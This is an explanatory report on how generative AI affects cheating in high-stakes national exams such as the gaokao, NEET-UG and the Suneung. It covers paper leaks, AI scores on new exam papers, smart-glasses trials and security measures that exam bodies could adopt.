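# Generative AI and cheating in high-stakes national exams

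## How a national exam runs and what AI changes for cheats

A national exam is set for a whole country by a public agency, the exam body, and its results decide who enters a school, a university or a profession. Cheating in these exams is far older than computers, and in some countries it is an organised trade with brokers, insiders and hired experts. Generative AI is software that writes text or makes images on request, and current versions can also read a question from a photograph and answer it. This helps cheats get answers, but it does much less to solve their other problems.

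### Why one result counts for so much

The largest of these exams is China's gaokao, the university entrance exam held each June. Some 12.9 million students were due to sit it in 2026, down from 13.35 million the year before, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026). China has no widely used application process built on school records and essays, so the gaokao is often a school-leaver's only way to impress admissions officials, as Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. Most candidates will get into college, but which kind is less certain. Caixin Global's *Chart of the Day* (2026) put the gross admission rate for all higher education at 80.21% in 2025, but the rate for standard four-year degrees at only 36.51% in 2024.

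India has too few medical places even for the candidates who qualify. The National Testing Agency (NTA) runs NEET-UG, the entrance test for undergraduate medical study. The Hitavada's *Over 2.7 lakh candidates skipped NEET-UG re-test* (2026) reports 2.279 million registrations for the 2026 test and 2.205 million candidates present on 3 May. The NTA cancelled that sitting nine days later amid allegations that real questions had leaked before the exam. The replacement on 21 June had 1,999,895 test-takers, of whom 1.121 million qualified. *NEET UG 2026 Re-Exam Records Lowest Attendance in Recent Years* (2026), from the coaching company ALLEN, gives a little over 129,000 places for the main medical degree. That is about fifteen test-takers and nearly nine qualified candidates per place, though some of those who qualified will take dentistry or another health course instead.

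So many candidates have such close scores that a single question matters. In NEET-UG 2024, a right answer earned four marks out of 720 and a wrong answer lost one. The NTA had accepted two answers to one question about atoms. India's then Chief Justice, Chandrachud (2024), held in *Vanshika Yadav versus Union of India & Ors* that only one was correct, and the Supreme Court ordered the NTA to revise the marks and ranks.

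Channels Television's *JAMB To Release 2026 UTME First Day Results Today* (2026) reported 2,243,816 registrations for Nigeria's UTME, the entrance exam for universities and other colleges, up 10.5% in a year. South Korea's Suneung is smaller, but the country halts takeoffs and landings during its English listening test. The exam had 551,864 applicants, 1,312 centres and about 75,000 invigilators, according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). Financial News' *196,000 Repeat Test-Takers Take This Year's CSAT... Highest in 23 Years* (2026) reported that 173,706 of the applicants, close to a third, had already left school, which suggests how much people value a better score.

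The Suneung also shows that a high-stakes national exam may not decide everything. The plan for 2027 entry allocates 80.3% of places to early admissions and 19.7% to the regular round, where Suneung scores count most, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2027 University Admissions Announced*. Early admission can still require a minimum Suneung score, so the exam can affect both routes.

Governments have a reason to keep such exams despite the pressure they create. In NTU's *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), two education researchers write that much of Asia regards them as the great equaliser, a contest in which effort counts for more than family. Even small-scale fraud could badly damage that reputation.

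### The path of an exam paper

Exam bodies rarely explain publicly how a paper gets from its writers to the exam hall. The NTA had to explain this in court after thieves copied the NEET-UG 2024 paper on the morning of the exam, and Chandrachud recorded its account in detail.

From August to December 2023, experts first drafted questions in workshops in a restricted area of the NTA's office and sealed their work every day. In February 2024, subject experts built two independent papers under camera surveillance. A dishonest question writer can still memorize or copy the questions and sell them, and security at later stages can't prevent this. Open Magazine's *CBI Cracks NEET-UG 2026 Paper Leak* (2026) reports that the charge sheet for the 2026 exam accuses NTA subject experts of leaking questions through brokers and coaching operators.

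Experts spent the first week of March vetting the papers and working through every question, so a leak at this stage can include the answers too. The NTA lodged question papers and answer keys separately. Translation then lets more people read the paper before exam day, and any translator can leak what they translate. The June 2026 retest ran in 13 languages, according to NDTV's *More than 20 lakh aspirants, one exam, 7 lakh officials* (2026).

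On 31 March 2024 the manuscripts went to two printing presses, and each press produced 24 versions with the questions in a different order. Shuffling makes it harder to copy from a neighbour, but it doesn't protect against a press worker who takes a page home, since every version has the same questions.

Transport offers the most chances for theft. A private logistics firm carried the booklets in trunks with electronic locks and satellite tracking. Two banks in each city held one paper each in their vaults, and the NTA told its city coordinators which bank's paper to use only on exam day. Twelve centres received the wrong set, though no fraud was involved, and candidates at eight of them answered it in full. In Hazaribagh, electric rickshaws carried the trunks from the bank to the exam centre, which the court thought unsuitable. The breach there happened after delivery, in a school's strongroom.

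At the door, staff compare each candidate with the registration record to catch impersonation, in which someone else sits the exam in the candidate's place. Xinhua lists impersonation among the targets of the Chinese education ministry's 2026 campaigns. During the exam, a candidate can copy, get help from a corrupt invigilator, or receive live assistance, meaning answers sent from outside. Officials can also seat a weak candidate where help is available.

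At the marking stage, people can change the answer sheets. The NTA told the court of a plan in Godhra, where a deputy superintendent had allegedly agreed with some candidates to fill in their sheets after the test. Police made arrests before the exam started. At the results stage, an insider can alter marks or a merit list, and outsiders can put up fake result pages or sell fake offer letters.

India's *Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Act, 2024* covers nearly all of this. It lists fifteen offences, including leaking question papers or answer keys, tampering with answer sheets, computers and seating plans, and faking websites and admit cards. Nobody knows how common each offence is. Boateng (2019), in *Examination Malpractice in Low-Income Contexts*, found little research on the types of malpractice and even less on what works against them. Most public information comes from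 courts, police allegations and newspapers, which record the schemes that failed.

### What a cheat needs

To cheat while sitting the exam in person, a candidate needs the questions, correct answers, and a way to get those answers in time to use them. The Hazaribagh theft provided all three, and the court record includes times for most steps. According to the NTA, the intruder entered the strongroom at 8:02 in the morning, photographed the paper and left at 9:23. The solvers had the images by about 9:30. Investigators found that candidates saw the paper only after 10:15 and left for their centres after noon. The exam began at 2 pm. About 155 of the more than 2.3 million candidates appear to have benefited.

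According to the investigators' account in Top Indian News' *CBI unveils sequence of NEET-UG 2024 paper leak in Hazaribagh*, the ring had brought medical students to Hazaribagh to solve the paper, and the police had arrested seven alleged solvers. AI can take over the solving. A ring with a capable model does not have to find, pay and transport people who can answer 180 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and it has fewer accomplices who might talk. It still has to get into the strongroom and get the answers to its customers. Faster answers would not have made much difference that morning, since the solving took perhaps an hour of a six-hour operation, but speed matters far more when the questions come out only after the exam has begun.

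An early case of that sort comes from state-level, not national, recruitment exams in Telangana, India, in 2023. According to allegations reported in The News Minute's *TSPSC paper leak*, an examiner sent the paper from the exam centre to the main accused, who worked with four helpers and an AI chatbot to find the answers and relayed them to candidates' earpieces. The alleged price was 2 to 3 million rupees per candidate, roughly $24,000 to $37,000 at the time. The same man allegedly sold another exam's paper to about 25 people as an ordinary leak, for 2.5 to 3 million rupees each. The similar prices are consistent with customers paying mainly for access to the paper rather than for the solving, though one ring's prices are thin evidence.

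Smart glasses have a camera and a speaker or lens display, and can exchange data with an AI service. The camera captures the questions and the glasses deliver the answers, so nobody has to bribe an examiner. Cameras and earpieces could do the same with a remote human expert, but AI lets one person attempt alone what used to take a group. The Korea Herald links the stricter checks at the 2026 Suneung to a confession by the top scorer in that year's tax accountant exam, who had used AI and digital devices. An exam body can prevent this kind of cheating by keeping the glasses out of the exam room or, since they usually need a connection, by blocking it.

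AI helps with other kinds of exam fraud in different ways. In impersonation, it can make or alter a photograph so that a false identity passes, but the impersonator already knows the subject and doesn't need it for answers. Someone selling a fake leak doesn't need real questions, only a paper that looks convincing to anxious buyers, and AI can write one in minutes. Coursework, which is done outside the exam hall and counts towards the final grade, is the most exposed. The student already has the question, has days to answer it and hands in the result openly, so AI only has to supply the answer.

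### When cheating pays

The economist Gary Becker argued that people break the law when the expected reward exceeds the expected cost, and Mehta and Panwar (2026), in *India's examination crisis*, apply this to exam fraud. In its simplest form, cheating pays when

p × G > q × L

where p is the chance that the fraud succeeds, G the gain from success, q the chance of being caught and L the loss from the penalty. Suppose a ban would cost a candidate three times what the university place is worth. Cheating then pays only if success is more than three times as likely as getting caught. If the chance of being caught is 15%, the scheme must work at least 45% of the time. A candidate relying on a friend's hurried guesses might reach 30% and stay honest. With reliable answers the figure might be 60%. (These numbers are invented, and real candidates are probably bad at estimating either chance. Some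 also have a conscience, which the formula leaves out.)

AI affects p most directly because it provides better answers sooner, but this only helps candidates who can already get the questions out and the answers in. Its effect on q is less clear. A lone candidate has no accomplices to inform on them or lead police to them, which lowers the risk, but still has to carry a device into a hall where people are looking for one. AI doesn't change G, since there are as many medical places as before. Governments set L, and South Korea wants to bar people who cheat with AI from the Suneung for up to ten years, according to The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026).

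The formula also omits what an attempt costs, which may be where AI matters most. Hiring experts takes money and contacts, while answers from a chatbot cost almost nothing. The saving is minor for a ring that charges millions of rupees, but it can make cheating possible for a candidate with no money and no broker.

Laws written against cheating rings are a poor fit for that candidate. India's 2024 act set prison terms of three to five years for individual offenders, and five to ten years with a fine of at least 10 million rupees for organised crime. The bill's statement of objects exempts candidates, who remain subject to the exam body's administrative rules. Parliament amended the act in 2026, and Vikaspedia's *Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) lists stringent action against organised fraud among the amendment's aims.

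Mehta and Panwar doubt that security and punishment can be enough, because closing one channel for cheating tends to open another while the reward stays the same. They would reduce that reward, G, by admitting students in several stages and offering more places. Their reasoning is sound, but no exam body can make those changes by itself, and certainly not before next year's exam, though it can work on p and q.

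### Why most alarms can be false

Screening everybody would catch more cheats and so raise q, but when cheating is rare, even a check that rarely flags honest candidates can flag more of them than cheats. Suppose 500 of an exam's 500,000 candidates cheat, so the base rate (the share of candidates who cheat) is 0.1%. A check that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates (the false-positive rate) would flag 450 cheats and 4,995 honest candidates. About 8% of the 5,445 people flagged would be guilty.

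Catching the last 10% of cheats would barely help, since it would add only 50 correct flags. For nine in ten flagged candidates to be guilty, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.01%. At that rate, about 50 of the 499,500 honest candidates would be wrongly flagged, alongside the 450 cheats correctly flagged.

| Honest candidates wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
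|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 4,995 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 450 | about 500 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 450 | about 50 | 90% |

Real base rates may be lower still. The Korea Times reported 111 alleged cases involving electronic devices at the 2026 Suneung, about one for every 5,000 applicants. If cheats are that rare, fewer than 2% of the candidates flagged by the 1% check would be guilty. The true number of cases is surely higher than the number detected, and a researcher interviewed in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (Liu, 2026) believes that far more go unreported. An exam body therefore has to choose its threshold without knowing the base rate.

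A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Applying another check with the same error rates to the 5,445 flagged candidates leaves 405 cheats and about 50 honest people, so 89% of those still flagged are guilty. Most of that gain disappears if both checks wrongly flag the same honest people, such as those with an unusual but innocent way of working.

Physical evidence avoids part of this problem, because an invigilator who finds a phone does not need statistics to prove it is there. But finding it does not establish whether the owner meant to cheat or forgot to hand it in. In the 111 South Korean cases, officials caught only five people using a device.

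## Testing how well AI answers real exam papers

An exam body can test how much AI would help a cheat by giving its own exam to AI models. Teams in South Korea and China have done this with recent exam papers, and the best models now score as high as the best candidates. It is less clear how much of that score a cheat could get in the exam hall, because most of these tests gave the models clean copies of the questions.

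### How to run the test

The exam paper has to be new, because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include past papers and their worked solutions. A high score on an old paper could therefore come from memory. In November 2026, a Korean newspaper gave an AI four questions from the previous year's Korean-language paper without the passage they were about, and it got all four right (장, 2026, *‘국어 지문도 안 봤는데 다 맞혔다’…수능 문제 쉽게 푸는 AI*). Because the paper had been online for a year, nobody can tell whether the AI had memorized it or worked out the answers from clues in the questions.

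Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*. They typed out all 46 maths questions within two hours of their release on the day of the November 2025 Suneung, and tested only models released before that day. Web search should also be off, since teachers and coaching companies post solutions within hours.

Someone cheating in the exam hall will usually have a photograph of the question, so tests of AI should include photographs too. Pyeon and colleagues tested models on typed text without the diagrams, typed text with them, and a picture of the whole question. Most models did worst with the picture, though Google's Gemini models did best with it. The pictures were clean crops from the official file, so an exam body should add handheld photographs of the printed paper, including some that are blurred or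 taken at an angle.

Experienced examiners should mark written answers without knowing who wrote them. In a test on the June 2026 gaokao, described in 羊城晚报's *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), two senior teachers marked the written answers blind and independently. An exam body could go further by having someone copy out the AI's answers by hand and mix them with real candidates' scripts, so that markers can't go easier or harder on a machine. It should also run each model several times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. The gaokao test used only each model's first answer.

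A time limit can greatly change a model's score. Suneung candidates have 100 minutes for 30 maths questions, which Pyeon and colleagues scaled up to 152 minutes for their 46. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took 565 minutes, and its score fell from 82.6 to 12.5 when they counted only answers given within the limit. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex, needed 72 minutes. Both models answered the questions one after another, but separate copies of a model can work on different questions at once, so an exam body should also record the time for each question.

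### Scores on the Suneung and the gaokao

*AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) reports the newest results, from the Suneung of 19 November 2026. A computer science student ran models from several companies on the exam as soon as the questions and answers were public. The models received the questions as text and the figures as images, and had no search or calculator. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 450 out of 450. They answered every elective paper in the test correctly, while a human candidate takes only a few.

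At least three candidates also got everything right, according to a preliminary count in Jung (2026), *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions*. About 540,000 people sat the exam (김 and 이, 2026, *국어 쉬워지고 수학 까다로워… 최대 규모 ‘사탐런’ 변수로*).

The gaokao test ran eight models through their chat websites, with reasoning set to maximum. The two best scored 708 out of 750 on the physics track, which put them among the top-ranked candidates whose exact scores Guangdong province hides. The testers pieced the questions together from copies circulating online, and used another province's geography paper because they could not get Guangdong's in full. These compromises make the exact score doubtful, but probably not the general level. In a second test, reported in 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026), Tencent's Yuanbao assistant scored 150 out of 150 in maths and 142 out of 150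 in Chinese. That article reads like promotion, so it deserves less weight.

Cheaper tools do less well. *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (김, 2026) reports that the broadcaster JTBC gave the 2026 Korean-language paper to a paid model, Claude Opus 5.5, which got all 56 questions right in about two minutes. The free version of ChatGPT scored 76, which would have earned the third-highest of nine grades the year before.

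| Exam | Model | Input | Score | Human comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suneung, all subjects, Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Text, figures as images | 450/450 | Level with the perfect scorers | 이 |
| Suneung, all subjects, Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Text, figures as images | 449.3/450 | Just below a perfect score | 이 |
| Suneung, Korean, Nov 2026 | ChatGPT, free version | Published exam paper | 76/100 | Grade 3, roughly the top 11% to 23% | 김 |
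| Gaokao, physics track, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, iFlytek Spark X2 | Chat website, one attempt | 708/750 | Guangdong's hidden top scorers | 羊城晚报 |
| Suneung, maths, Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Codex | Text only, and image only | 100% | Level with full marks | Pyeon and colleagues |

The student's Suneung test was unofficial, and its settings differed from those of an ordinary app, but a newspaper's separate test on the same exam supports its findings. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and maths questions correctly, in less than five minutes by its own estimate. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right in about ten seconds, but only 32 of the 46 maths questions. It marked 12 of the other 14 as unconfirmed, so a user would at least know to guess or skip them.

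AI models improved a lot in a year. In November 2025, GPT-5 Codex was the only one of 24 models to get full marks in maths from typed Korean text, and the weakest scored 21.7. In November 2026, LG's K-EXAONE 2.5 also got full marks in maths, despite finishing 35 points behind the leaders overall. Test results from two years ago are therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable an exam is to AI today.

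### What happens when the AI is in a pair of glasses

In the best-known trial on a real exam, two engineering professors at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) connected commercial smart glasses to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the final exam of an undergraduate computer networks course. A student wore the glasses and scored 92.5, according to Futurism's *Through AI Tinted Glasses*. The class average was 72, and Liu reported that the student's score ranked among the top five in a class of more than 100. Model Perspective's blog post *Why Exam Proctors Are Targeting Smart Glasses for Cheating Prevention* dates the trial to December 2025 and gives the exam's length as three hours.

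Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* calls this a controlled test, but it had only one wearer and produced one score on one paper. It does show that glasses can send a whole exam to a model and return the answers, but not whether an alert invigilator would have let the student keep the glasses on.

Journalists and video makers have since tried AI glasses on Suneung papers, with varying results. A reporter scored 90 in the November 2026 maths section in 15 minutes, according to 채's *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득* (2026). In June a technology blogger had finished a mock paper in 18 minutes with a single mistake, which 都市快报's *韩国一网红博主利用AI眼镜，仅用18分钟答完一份高考模拟卷，只答错一题* (2026) attributed to a scanning error. In 김's *'수학 6~7등급' 유명 유튜버, AI 안경 쓰고 수능 풀었더니⋯충격적 결과* (2026), a video maker who had earned grades of 6 or 7 in school maths, near the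 bottom of the scale, got 25 of 30 questions right on a past paper in about 51 minutes. This result may be the best indication of what a weak candidate could gain, although the AI may do better on an old paper than on a new one.

Another reporter tried a different pair of AI glasses on the 2026 Korean-language section, got through six questions in 50 minutes and scored 0 (박, 2026, *AI 글래스 쓰고 국어영역 모의 수능 만점 기대한 결과*). Claude Opus 5.5 got all 56 questions in the same section right when it worked from the published file. Part of the gap may come from the section's long passages, because one badly captured page could spoil several answers. Even in a brief maths demonstration in a shop, AI glasses sometimes failed to read a question or stopped responding (Jung, 2026, *AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds*).

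These are anecdotes, and people who make videos have a reason to publish the dramatic ones. Still, the spread from 0 to 90 on sections of the same exam suggests that p, a cheat's chance of success, now depends more on getting the questions to the model than on the model's ability. A summer 2026 HKUST study went further and compared two consumer devices on hardware, connection stability and real-time performance. An exam body that measures only the model's score will overestimate what a candidate with glasses can do today, and could be unprepared when the cameras improve.

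### Would harder or "AI-proof" questions help?

In 2025, AI models still did worse on harder exam questions. The models that Pyeon and colleagues tested averaged 93 to 97% on questions worth two or three marks, but 71% on those worth four. Examiners could try to write questions that AI can't answer, but the four-mark questions were also the ones they had designed to be hardest for people.

A year later, the best models had closed even that gap. The leading models got full marks on the 2026 maths section, which 김 and 이 describe as demanding. 장 reports that three AI systems also got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are far harder than any a national exam could set for ordinary school-leavers.

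Making a paper harder can increase the reward for cheating. If a harder paper lowers the average honest score from 60 to 45 while the AI still gets 98, the cheat's lead over an average honest candidate grows from 38 marks to 53. South Korea has also been moving away from very hard questions for reasons of fairness. Its 2026 exam excluded "killer questions" (Lee, 2026, *Suneung designed to exclude 'killer questions,' as Korean section deemed easier*), which are extremely hard and which critics say favour students with expensive private tutors. Bringing them back would hurt honest candidates without stopping a cheat who has a good model.

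Diagrams offer some protection against weak tools. In the newspaper's test, the free version of Perplexity left two questions blank because it couldn't read a chart and a graph, and it got one geometry question wrong. But GPT-5 Codex had answered all 46 of the 2025 maths questions correctly from text alone, including eight whose figures it never saw, so the wording evidently gave enough information. Questions that can't be answered without the picture would be a better obstacle, but they would put blind and partially sighted candidates at a disadvantage unless the exam body prepared an equivalent version. The protection would probably not last long, because models now read images well.

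Essay questions have more support as a remedy. *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) reports that South Korea's National Education Commission has proposed considering written-response and essay questions for the Suneung. It also quotes the president of the Korea AI Education Association, who says the change would not prevent AI cheating. The evidence supports this view. In October 2026, students used smart glasses in essay-based entrance tests at universities including Yonsei University and the University of Seoul. In the gaokao test, the eight models' Chinese essays earned between 53 and 57 marks out of 60.

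A long answer does take more time to copy out. A multiple-choice answer fits on a lens as a single digit, but the best gaokao essay ran to 1,228 characters, which a candidate would have to copy by hand while appearing to think. Answers with full working are also awkward to copy. One model lost marks on the last maths question for using university notation, and a school-leaver who did the same might attract attention.

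Written answers would mean slower and less consistent marking for honest candidates. A university chancellor quoted in *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (Jung, 2026) thinks that marking so many by hand would be virtually impossible, and that AI marking would favour conventional answers. "Virtually impossible" seems too strong. If two teachers each spent five minutes on one essay from each of 540,000 candidates, the marking would take 90,000 hours, or 30 hours each for 3,000 teachers. China already includes an essay in an exam with more than twenty times as many candidates. Consistency is harder to guarantee. More than 130 Seoul schools are testing a tool that proposes marks for written answers, up from 66 in 2025, but according to the same article, teachers and researchers still see trust as a major challenge.

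Setting questions in a local language is a weak defence against AI cheating when a lot of text in that language is online, as with Korean and Chinese. AI models have far less text to learn from in a language such as Assamese, so they probably make more mistakes in it. Translating the questions before solving them can narrow the gap. Pyeon and colleagues gave models questions in Korean with an English instruction to translate them first, and many of the models did better, including most of the open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run themselves).

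AI's weakness in some languages also can't protect an exam that candidates may take in English, such as NEET-UG, because a cheat could choose the version AI handles best. Removing a version would make the exam much less fair to candidates whose schools teach in that language. An exam body with several versions should test AI on each one, because a good score in Korean is weak evidence of how well AI would do in Assamese or Hausa.

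### Models that run without a connection

Most of the results above come from models on company servers, which candidates can reach only with an internet connection. A model stored on a phone would keep working if the exam body blocked the signal or if AI companies suspended their services, as some Chinese firms do during the gaokao. Small open-weight models can run this way, so their scores matter even though larger models rank higher.

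In November 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7% on the Suneung maths questions, or 44 correct answers out of 46, and the run cost about one cent. The model has about 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 3.6 billion at each step, so it needs much less computing power than its size implies.

Pyeon and colleagues ran the model through an online service, so its score was not achieved on a phone. A phone must store all the parameters, including those idle at a given moment. Even when compressed to four bits each, 20 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes, more working memory than most phones can spare. A phone would also run the model more slowly and could overheat during a long exam.

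The model also had the advantage of clean input, because researchers had typed out the questions and checked every formula. A candidate would need another program on the phone to turn photographs into text, and each misread symbol could lose a mark. The model is more than a year old, though, and small models released since then are probably better. An exam body can measure the remaining risk by running the best current small model on an ordinary phone with every connection switched off, starting from photographs of its own new paper.

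## Keeping the questions secret before exam day

A candidate who gets the questions days before the exam can memorise the answers and doesn't need a camera or a connection in the hall. A leak therefore bypasses almost every measure an exam body can take on the day. The NTA cancelled NEET-UG 2026 over a leak that, according to investigators, began with experts it had hired to prepare the paper.

### How the NEET-UG 2026 paper got out

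The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigating agency, filed a 94-page charge sheet on 28 July 2026. Its contents are still allegations. All 14 accused pleaded not guilty on 21 November, according to Prokerala's *NEET-UG 2026 paper leak* (2026), and the court scheduled the trial for 25 November.

The NTA's experts prepared the paper in four stages, which DT Next lists as item writing, moderation, vetting and translation. Ideally, different people handle each stage, but the charge sheet says many experts worked on several. From moderation onwards they could see the final sets of questions. During translation, a single expert could see all four final versions of the paper.

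Three experts, in chemistry, botany and physics, allegedly used this access to copy questions. According to NDTV's *Memorising Questions, Using Chits*, the chemistry expert spent three days back-translating 135 questions from three sets (turning translations back into the original language to check that the meaning had survived). The expert allegedly noted questions on small slips of paper and memorised the easier ones to write down in a hotel room at the end of the day. The botany expert allegedly marked the matching passages in school textbooks. The physics expert allegedly dictated questions to another of the accused, who typed them up.

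Nobody searched the experts on their way in or out of the confidential section. NDTV's *No Live CCTV, No Frisking* reports that the NTA also had no control room where staff watched the cameras live, and that it kept footage for only 20 to 25 days. The confidential work ended on 7 April, so even the last day's footage would have been gone by 2 May, the day before the exam and ten days before the CBI registered its case.

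The questions allegedly went first to a few students in private "special classes". NDTV's *Anatomy Of NEET Paper Leak* describes biology classes for ten selected candidates and similar chemistry classes, with money collected from parents. A coaching operator allegedly put the chemistry questions into mock tests and shared them in a WhatsApp group. An intermediary who had students in the classes then allegedly used their notebooks to produce a typed question paper, which a chain of brokers sold across several states.

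According to NDTV's *Hyundai Verna, Telegram, Kerala Hostel*, brokers handed over 11 printed sets beside a road in Rajasthan on 30 April. The buyer left four candidates' original school marksheets as security and would owe money only if more than 150 of the exam's 180 questions matched. Other copies circulated as files on Telegram and WhatsApp. Sellers had reportedly been asking for 1 to 2.5 million rupees, but late on 2 May a candidate's brother allegedly paid 30,000 rupees for nearly 450 solved questions. The price probably collapsed as copies spread, since anyone who bought a file could resell it.

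It is unclear how many of the real questions the buyers had. Unnamed sources in NDTV's *95-100% Similarity In 'Guess Paper' Questions Compared To NEET Paper* said a guess paper (a set of predicted questions sold to candidates) contained all 90 biology questions and 35 of the 45 in chemistry, or 125 in total. Outlook India reported a complete match in chemistry but a partial one in biology. Hindustan Times' *Annual audits, coaching scrutiny, compensation for cancellations* (2026) put the total at around 120. The charge sheet should be the most reliable source, but press accounts of it give no total. The 135 it mentions is the number of chemistry questions one expert handled, not the number that matched the exam. Even 120 correct answers would earn 480 of the 720 marks.

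### Fewer eyes on the full paper

Splitting the work limits what one dishonest expert can sell. A translator who sees only 15 of the 45 chemistry questions can leak 60 marks' worth instead of 180. Splitting is hardest in translation, because each language needs its own translators. Outlook India reports that the NTA appoints two translators per language, and that 26 or 27 people had links to the chemistry paper alone.

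Dividing the questions among more translators also means trusting more people. Suppose 24 translators each see all 45 chemistry questions, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them (an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak is about 2.4%. With 72 translators who see 15 questions each, it rises to about 7%, though people with fewer questions to sell may be less tempted. The exam body would accept more frequent small leaks to avoid a very large one. That is probably a good trade, although a leak of 15 questions could still force a retest when one question can change a candidate's rank.

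Someone also has to check the finished paper. After the 2024 leak, the Indian government asked the High-Level Committee of Experts, led by K. Radhakrishnan, a former head of the country's space agency, to review the NTA's exams. The committee's report, *Reformation of National Common Entrance Testing in India* (2024), has chief setters and vetters inspect the paper as candidates will see it. So even if an exam body keeps most of its experts from seeing the full paper, it still has to trust a few who do.

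Machine translation on an offline computer could reduce the number of translators. But the committee expects experts to correct the software's errors, so people would still read the questions in every language.

### Searches, cameras and memory

Searches can stop experts from carrying phones, papers and slips out. The committee wanted no phones, laptops, storage devices or internet in the room where experts set and vet papers. It also told teams to shred their rough work every day. In 2026, the chemistry expert allegedly made the slips from sheets provided for rough work, according to Free Press Journal's *NEET UG 2026 Paper Leak*. Counting the sheets out and back in might have caught this, and would cost almost nothing.

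Cameras help only if someone watches the footage live or can check it later. The committee recommended that printing presses keep footage for at least a year. If the NTA had applied the same rule to its own confidential section, investigators could have checked what the experts did there.

None of this stops an expert from remembering questions. Singh (2026), in *NEET-UG 2026*, quotes unnamed sources who say that secure rooms don't help when experts can leave each night and teach. The experts remembered the questions when they left, though accounts differ on where they went. The sources say they went home to Pune every evening, but according to the charge sheet they stayed in Delhi, which is more plausible because Pune is more than 1,000 km away.

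The surest remedy is to isolate the experts until the exam is over. For NEET-UG 2026, that would have meant isolating dozens of translators with jobs and families for at least 26 days after the confidential work ended. Shortening the gap between translation and the exam would make isolation more bearable, but it would leave less time to print and transport the papers.

It would be easier to avoid hiring people with an obvious reason to leak. The Pioneer's *NEET-UG leak* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants the NTA to check whether experts own or teach at coaching centres, or have relatives taking the exam. Confidentiality declarations are weaker protection, since all three accused experts had signed them.

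### Several papers and a late choice

An exam body can prepare several papers and choose one at random just before the exam. If a thief has copied k of the n papers, the chance that the thief has the right one is k/n. If one of four papers is stolen, someone who buys it has a 25% chance of getting the real exam.

In 2026 this protection seems to have been weak, because the same experts worked on several sets. If the chemistry expert's three sets were among the four final ones, anyone with those sets had a 75% chance of having the right chemistry questions. Some files on sale held about 500 questions, close to the 540 in three full papers. That is consistent with sellers including every version they had, though nobody has published a full comparison.

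Having several papers at least gave candidates more to learn. Memorising 500 questions in a few days is hard, and one student who allegedly offered the paper to others scored only 107 out of 720. But many candidates have studied the subject for years and would recognise a question and its answer after reading them once or twice. Choosing the paper late works much better when a separate team prepares each one.

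The parliamentary committee would go further and have the NTA draw its papers from a large, constantly updated question bank, without the setters knowing which questions will appear. If an expert remembered 135 chemistry questions from a bank of 3,000, a random draw of 45 would include about two of them.

Choosing the paper late can also lead to mistakes on exam day. In the 2024 mix-up over which bank's paper to use, about 3,307 candidates sat the wrong one.

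### Theft closer to the exam hall

Choosing the paper late gives no protection once it has reached the exam centre. The thief in Hazaribagh in 2024 entered the school's strongroom through a rear door, according to the NTA's account to the Supreme Court of India (2024). He opened a trunk from the back so that its seal stayed intact, photographed the paper and resealed the envelope. Under the NTA's procedure, two invigilators and two candidates witness the opening of the trunks at 1:15 pm, but by then the photographs had been out for nearly four hours.

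The school's cameras recorded the intruder, but the exam went ahead. Images of the question paper went over WhatsApp from Hazaribagh to Patna, in a neighbouring state, where about 30 of the 155 suspected beneficiaries sat the exam. The petitioners argued that the leak had happened two days earlier, before the papers reached the bank, but the court found no evidence of a systemic leak.

African exam bodies have faced the same weakness in the last hours before an exam. Kenya's exam body, KNEC, has described much of its problem as "early exposure", in which people open sealed papers after they are collected but before the exam starts. KNEC responded by making schools collect the afternoon paper separately, so the paper no longer sat in schools all morning.

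Tighter control can hurt honest candidates too. In May 2025 an English paper run by the West African Examinations Council (WAEC) started hours late in parts of Nigeria, and some candidates wrote by torchlight. WAEC apologised and said the difficulties came mainly from its efforts to prevent a leak. An exam body that holds papers back until the last moment needs either very reliable transport or a way to avoid transporting them.

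### Encrypted delivery and printing at the centre

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. An exam body can send the encrypted question paper to every centre days ahead and release the key shortly before the exam. The Radhakrishnan committee recommended this for pen-and-paper exams, with each centre printing its own copies. This method would have stopped the Hazaribagh theft, because the strongroom would have held no readable question papers at eight in the morning.

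The system fails if someone steals the key, or if a thief already controls the centre's server when the key arrives. The committee wanted the NTA to replace outdated encryption methods and to hire outside experts to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Encryption also can't protect questions that someone copied before the file existed, so it would not have stopped the 2026 leak.

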